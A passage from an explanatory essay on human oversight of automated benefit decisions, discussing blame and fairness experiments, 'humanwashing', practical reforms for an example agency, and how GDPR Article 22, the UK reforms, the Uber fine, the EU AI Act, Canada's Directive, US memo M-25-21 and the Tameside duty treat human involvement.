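They prefer involved interaction where it is possible, but argue that it has an unavoidable trade-off. Each real query reveals something about what the program is doing, so more queries make the decision easier to explain. But more queries also mix the human's contribution with the machine's, which makes it harder to tell which caused a bad result. With a single decision at the end, it is obvious who decided but much less clear what the decision was based on.

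This trade-off is an argument about typical systems, and the mathematics doesn't prove it. For software with fixed rules, like most benefit systems, an investigator could change one of the recorded answers, run the case again and see whether the result changes. This wouldn't settle the matter if the examiner and the software each made an error that was enough to stop the payment, because correcting either one alone would change nothing. Systems that learn, or that give different outputs on different runs, would be harder to test this way. But "unavoidable" seems too strong for a workflow with fixed rules and good records.

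The value of the clear attribution at the other end is also doubtful. A signature shows who signed, not who should answer for the decision, and a moral crumple zone depends on people confusing the two. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. When nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, the courts divided liability according to the worker's exposure at each. A similar approach might work between an agency and its software vendor, but it would be less useful inside one agency, because the agency pays the compensation whichever official was at fault.

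*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may blame a system more if it gives reasons for its decisions, because we judge one another partly by our reasons. An explanation meant to help identify the humans responsible could then make them harder to identify.

### Whom people blame, and what they think is fair

Several experiments on how the public assigns blame have produced conflicting results. In two US survey samples totaling 2,765 people, respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. When the judge had ignored a recommendation of prison, the increase was about 6%. The effects were small (Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard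 deviations, ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 across the experiment's conditions), and there was no significant difference in a third sample. The algorithm did not reduce blame for the judge in any of the samples.

A survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands similarly found that participants held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. But they held a body less responsible when an outside firm had developed the algorithm than when the body had built its own, which supports Green's worry about vendors. In China, by contrast, 1,098 respondents blamed the government less for an administrative error if AI had made the decision or assisted with it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* found in eight studies of hiring that people were also less likely to hold the organisation responsible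 when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The studies differed in the countries, errors and questions they covered, and any of these differences might explain why the results disagree.

These findings concern perceived accountability. A minister may still have to explain a failure to parliament when the public instead blames an adviser, who may never get a hearing. An agency that buys its software still makes the decisions and owes claimants its reasons, whatever survey respondents think of the vendor.

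The difference matters even more for fairness. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one that Amsterdam had proposed. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 others one of eight versions of a scenario. In half the versions, the AI sent the property owner a warning by itself. In the other half, a civil servant evaluated its output and decided.

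Participants rated the civil servant with AI as more able, more benevolent and more honest and principled ("integrity") than the AI alone. The effect sizes (η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the difference accounts for) were 0.32, 0.18 and 0.24, which are large for this kind of study. Participants who perceived more ability and integrity also tended to see the whole process as fairer. But average benevolence ratings were below the midpoint in both groups, at −0.49 for the civil servant with AI and −1.68 for the AI alone, on a scale from −3 to 3. Whether the AI used rules or probabilities made no significant difference to perceived integrity.

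Two earlier comparisons, one by some of the same researchers, found no benefit from adding a human. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this was partly because the human in those studies only supervised the AI, whereas the human in their own study made the decision. That is plausible, though the studies also measured perceptions differently.

The participants were reacting to a description, so they couldn't know how much time the civil servant had or whether the civil servant could see anything beyond the AI's output. An agency could presumably earn the same good opinion by describing the examiner's signature as a human decision. The results are good evidence that people want a human to decide, but they don't show whether the human in a given office really does.

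### "Humanwashing"

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term, by analogy with greenwashing, for exploiting this good opinion by using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. They object to the word "loop" in particular. It fits early remote-controlled machines, in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back, but a decision system usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" also means being kept informed, so the phrase can suggest control where a person merely receives information.

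Rather than refer to a "loop", the paper proposes that agencies state who is involved and at what point, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether their involvement makes any difference. The senior owner's monthly report in the example fails on nearly all of these. The paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is, and an agency could mislead people just as well with the term "human oversight". Still, it is useful to check for a missing return path. The example currently lacks one because a dispute on the phone can't change what happens to the next claimant with the same old wage record.

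### Joining the jobs up

The agency can build that return path with a few rules, starting with a proper handover. If advisers only have to send a dispute, they have done their duty even if nobody reads it, so the dispute should stay open until the triage officer has moved the case or explained why not. Anything still undecided on day 10 goes to the senior owner or a deputy, who has four days to act. At 100 disputes a month, about five would arrive each working day.

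The four people also need one shared log. Green proposes tracking overrides, for instance to check for racial disparities. But a log that records only what junior staff do will mostly produce evidence against them. It should also record what they were unable to do, such as make a move the system refused because the month's 150 were used up, or see the wage record before signing. The log should also include warnings to the owner and the date the owner read them.

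Staff also need protection when they object. Chiodo and colleagues list "lacking courage" among the human failures, but the courage needed to refuse to sign depends largely on how the agency treats people who refuse. If the examiner's targets count only signed files, refusing makes the examiner look slow. The agency could count a refusal for lack of evidence as a finished file, require a written reply to it within a week, and let the examiner send a copy to the ombudsman. Some staff might use this to avoid difficult cases, so a supervisor should check a sample of the refusals.

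Somebody still has to answer for the whole arrangement, and in the example that is the senior owner. The owner should sign the figures that determine what everyone else can do, including the share of calls that get through, the 150 moves, the minutes per file and the 14 days. This makes it hard to pass the blame down to the examiner.

It could also make the owner the next moral crumple zone, if the ministry controls the budget and the owner has only the title. The log should therefore also include the owner's requests to the ministry, such as for the three full-time examiners needed to check every flag, and the ministry's replies.

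## Which forms of involvement does the law require?

The agency in the example could adopt a proper handover and a shared log at any time. Whether the law requires them depends on the agency's country, the kind of software it uses and, quite often, whether a human already counts as involved. Nearly all the relevant rules impose duties on the agency or its software supplier. An examiner who does a poor check will generally answer to a manager, and the agency to a regulator or a court.

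### How a human takes a decision outside Article 22

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22(1) prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as stopping someone's benefit. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law.

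An agency can also avoid the prohibition by involving a human, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. So Article 22(1) doesn't strictly require any of the four forms of involvement, but it gives agencies a reason to use some of them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the test in the EU-wide guidelines of 2018, under which the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. The test combines evidence inspection with power over the outcome, both held by the same person before the decision takes effect. It doesn't mention contact or authority to halt the system.

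In the example, the 850 flagged renewals that nobody moves are solely automated decisions. The triage officer may glance at the reason code on each but can only send a case elsewhere, so the glance probably doesn't count as the involvement the law requires. The 150 cases in manual review fall outside the prohibition only if whoever decides them can see the evidence and change the result. An examiner whose findings are advisory can't change the result.

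In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule by having another organisation produce its risk scores and leaving the final decision to its own staff. In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it decisively. If a separate fraud unit with its own legal identity produced the flags in the example, and the agency's staff nearly always followed them, that unit would have to comply with Article 22 itself.

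It is less clear how a court would tell whether a score was decisive, since staff who follow nearly every flag may do so because the flags are nearly always right.

### Human intervention after the decision

Article 22(3) uses "human intervention" in a different sense. If an organisation makes a solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), separates the two senses. Under Article 22(1), a human takes part before the decision and so keeps it from being solely automated, while under Article 22(3) the human is a safeguard after a solely automated decision.

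The right in Article 22(3) clearly includes contact with an official. It would mean little unless the official could also examine the evidence and reverse the result. But the article doesn't require anyone to delay acting on the decision during this review, so a person could use the right in full and still go without money while waiting.

The gap is bigger for benefit claimants. Public agencies usually automate decisions under the exception for decisions authorized by statute, which Article 22(3) doesn't cover. The statute itself must contain suitable safeguards, so claimants depend on what their legislature chose, which might be a full review by an official with the file or something much more limited.

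The UK's newer version closes this gap. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025:

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C sets out the safeguards.
- Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

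Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since 5 February 2026 people have had the right under Article 22C to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply even when a statute authorises the automation. (Samiul Huq is not the Chicago professor of the same surname who doubts the case for a right to a human decision.)

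In exchange, the UK has dropped much of the old prohibition. *Humans in the Lead*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), describes the Act as relaxing some restrictions and allowing fully automated decisions for important public interest tasks. As far as these articles are concerned, a British agency could probably keep the 14-day rule for renewals that involve no sensitive data if it provided the safeguards. Like those in Article 22(3), the safeguards don't include a pause in the countdown.

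Rights that depend on a request also help only the people who make one. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. In the example, 80 of the 200 wrongly flagged people never phoned, and they presumably would not have used this right either.

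### How regulators recognise a token check

According to the 2018 guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Regulators have since tried to work out how to recognise this in practice.

The AEPD recommends examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A prison officer who has to carry out a parole decision based partly on a predicted risk of reoffending has no authority to change the prediction or the decision. A clinician who reviews an automated diagnosis needs training in the right specialty to dispute it. Capacity covers the person's information, tools and time, and whether they can act before the decision takes effect. Someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour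 day would have to read about 21 pages a minute.

The criteria of diligence and independence concern pressure, and the example agency would have some trouble meeting them. People may hesitate to question a system that their employer has spent a lot of money on, or may suffer for disagreeing with it. The AEPD also mentions limits on how many decisions a person may dispute. The triage officer's 150 moves a month are arguably such a limit, and there are many more wrong flags than that.

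The Dutch document covers much of the same ground but is most useful on what the human adds. An assessor should have room to consider facts that the algorithm lacks, and without that room the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, a misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, or an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. In another example, an algorithm marks down a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had been at the dentist.

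Sometimes the assessor can get the necessary evidence only by contacting the person, so contact can matter to this test. An assessor who sees only "income above limit" would surely fail it. It is unclear whether one who sees the wage record but is not allowed to request the termination letter would pass.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also describes an insurance intermediary who tells assessors not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. These assessors might have every document and the formal power to pay, and still not be free to judge the claim. The regulator adds that attention to human intervention can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical whoever makes it. The Dutch childcare benefit demands are an example, since careful officials applied a ruinous rule. The regulator's document is a draft, which it planned to revise later in 2025, and its questions are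 meant as a design aid rather than a checklist.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets a tougher standard than the Spanish and Dutch criteria, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The paper calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. The Spanish and Dutch criteria mostly describe the conditions under which a person works, so an agency could meet them all while its examiners miss most of the errors. It wouldn't know this unless it measured how many they missed.

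One of the paper's examples is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017. Officers made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed the tool's rating. The paper recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is working on its own and arrange oversight accordingly. This seems a sensible default because the organisation has the workload figures and the files, which an outsider usually lacks.

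The EDPS also comes closest to recommending rerouting. It wants a welfare eligibility system to identify unclear cases, such as those in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and pass them to a human. The example agency's software instead starts the countdown when it finds such a conflict.

### The Uber fine

The largest fine so far under Article 22 was against a private company, Uber. The Dutch authority fined it €824,990,000 in August 2026 for unlawful automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them for persistently low ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their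 accounts were deactivated. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The company also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

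If the decision survives the appeal, two parts of it matter for benefit agencies. A temporary loss of income was serious enough for Article 22 to apply, so an agency can't defend wrongly stopping a payment merely by saying that it later restored it. Uber pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension, but the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. An agency therefore couldn't meet that standard just by offering a good phone line for disputes.

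The decision gives much less guidance about token review. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. If Uber had employed someone to click "approve" on each one, the Dutch authority would have had to decide whether that person's involvement was meaningful, and the case would have been harder to prove.

The threat of a fine may also affect a public body differently. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and to what extent, its regulator can fine public authorities. Where fines are allowed, they come out of the same public funds that pay the benefits.

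### Does the rule reward token involvement?

If Article 22(1) applies only to solely automated decisions, an agency can try to avoid it by having an official sign each decision. Six-minute checks of the example agency's 1,000 stops in a month would take an examiner 100 hours, compared with 500 hours for half-hour checks, and would still put an official's name on every letter.

The standard reply is that review by an examiner who has six minutes and gives a one-line reason fails the tests of meaningful involvement, so the agency would still be making solely automated decisions and would be in breach.

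This reading of the law seems right, but applying it depends on someone finding out how much the official was actually involved. The agency makes the initial judgement itself, in the impact assessment, where the guidelines say it should record the degree of human involvement. The claimant gets a letter signed by an official and has no way of knowing about the six minutes. A regulator would need to obtain and interpret the workloads, the screens and the record of departures. The Uber case needed none of this evidence and still took about six years after the CNIL received the first complaint in 2020.

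Another objection, which the tests don't resolve, is that real involvement also removes protections. Samiul Huq points out that the Article 22C safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. If a competent examiner has spent half an hour reading a claimant's file, the claimant has no right under Article 22C to make representations or contest the result. Benefits law may well provide an appeal, but Article 22C treats inspecting the evidence as a substitute for contact with the claimant, which is a poor substitute when only the claimant knows that the job has ended.

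One possible response is to loosen the legal limits on full automation. A British agency that uses a token human reviewer now mainly avoids the duties to inform people and hear them, whereas an EU agency with no statute authorizing the automation would be avoiding a prohibition. The EU may move in the same direction. According to PPC Land, a European Commission proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. Agencies would then have less reason to pay for a human reviewer, whether that person checks decisions or only signs them.

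### Rules that apply even when a human decides

A rule that applies whether or not the human's role is real, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is probably the better approach. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It applies to software that only makes recommendations as well as to software that decides.

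The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

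Article 14 therefore requires a power to suspend unusually clearly. Its provision on reversal is narrower than it looks, because reversing an output isn't the same as paying people back. It only partly requires evidence inspection. Overseers must understand the system, but Article 14 doesn't say they must see the claimant's records, and someone who understands the data match perfectly may still not know that a job ended on 3 March. Article 14 doesn't mention contact with the affected person.

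In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 generally requires a switch, not a gate, since the system may run as long as somebody can step in. For remote biometric identification, however, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do a person the most harm in those areas, as in the case of the man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested.

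The Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone, which partly answers Green's complaint about such policies. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the other requirements, such as those on data governance, accuracy and record keeping, have been applied.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation published on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the Act took effect, postponed them. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready.

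The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it, as would a simple data match like the one in the example. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both, whether or not they count as AI. The supplier of a system or the body using it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act, but each member state decides how far this applies to public authorities.

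Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that replace them. A department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, the software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, humans must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. They must check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date, which would catch the stale wage records without anyone having to phone.

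Because so much depends on the level, the questionnaire deserves as much scrutiny as the human does. Das and colleagues argue that the government's rating of the visa triage overlooked the harm of delay, which shows how a system can get a low score. Unlike any of the European rules, the Directive assigns its duties to a particular person, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. However, enforcement stays inside government, because the Treasury Board decides the consequences of a breach.

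In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. A system can therefore still be covered when a person signs off on the final decision. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

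The phrases "where practicable" and "where appropriate" give agencies a lot of discretion, and the official who can waive the requirements works for the agency that wants to use the system. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't have covered MiDAS, which Michigan's state unemployment agency used.

### The duty to inquire

English courts can also review decisions that an official makes on a computer's advice, using a precedent from a case about schools. In *Tameside*, reported in 1977, a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability, instead of replacing them as the previous council had planned. There was little time left to select the pupils, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

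The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Samiul Huq argues that the same duty applies when officials adopt AI recommendations. If the system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. The example agency looks a little like the minister, because it knows that some flags are wrong but the senior owner may never have found out how many.

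The main difficulty is that the duty is weak. The High Court explained in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014) that a public authority chooses how far to inquire, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more it needs to know about it to decide rationally.

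His argument is persuasive when an agency has never tested its software. It is less persuasive when the agency has run a single weak test, since a judge would probably hesitate to call that irrational. The argument also concerns how courts should apply *Tameside*, and no court has yet settled the point. The South African judgment on the relief grant, in which the court faulted the government for relying on databases it hadn't checked, suggests that judges can be receptive to this kind of reasoning.

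The duty could also cover information that an agency never collects. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers how the *Tameside* duty and equality law apply when public bodies fail to gather data on their own processes. An agency that does not log disputes or sample flags has this kind of gap. If a claimant won on this ground, the court would normally quash the decision and leave the authority to make it again. The authority would be the defendant, even if one examiner was responsible for the failure.

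The table compares the rules and treats the evidence and powers implied by a right to contest a decision as part of that right. Rerouting power is the form of involvement most often missing from the rules, although *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) recognises that automated triage can determine the type or quality of human judgement a case gets.

| Rule | Contact | Rerouting power | Evidence inspection | Power to suspend or reverse | Who answers for a breach |
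|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1), to take a decision outside the prohibition | Only where the evidence calls for it | No | Yes | Power to change one decision before it takes effect | The agency, to the data protection authority and courts |
| GDPR Article 22(3), for contract or consent | Yes, on request | No | Implied | Reversal of one decision implied, with no pause | The organisation, to the same bodies |
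| UK GDPR Article 22C | Yes, on request | No | Implied | Reversal of one decision implied, with no pause | The agency, to the UK regulator and courts |
| EU AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 for benefits | No | No | Partly: the system and its output | Yes, but repayment isn't mentioned | The supplier and the agency, to national authorities |
| Canada's Directive | Information on how to challenge a decision | No, though levels III and IV need points for human intervention | Implied at levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | A named senior official, within government |
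| US memorandum M-25-21 | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | No | Implied | A fail-safe where practicable, and an end to non-compliant use | The agency, within the executive branch |
| *Tameside* duty | No | No | Yes, and arguably of the system too | No, but a court can quash the decision | The public authority, in court |
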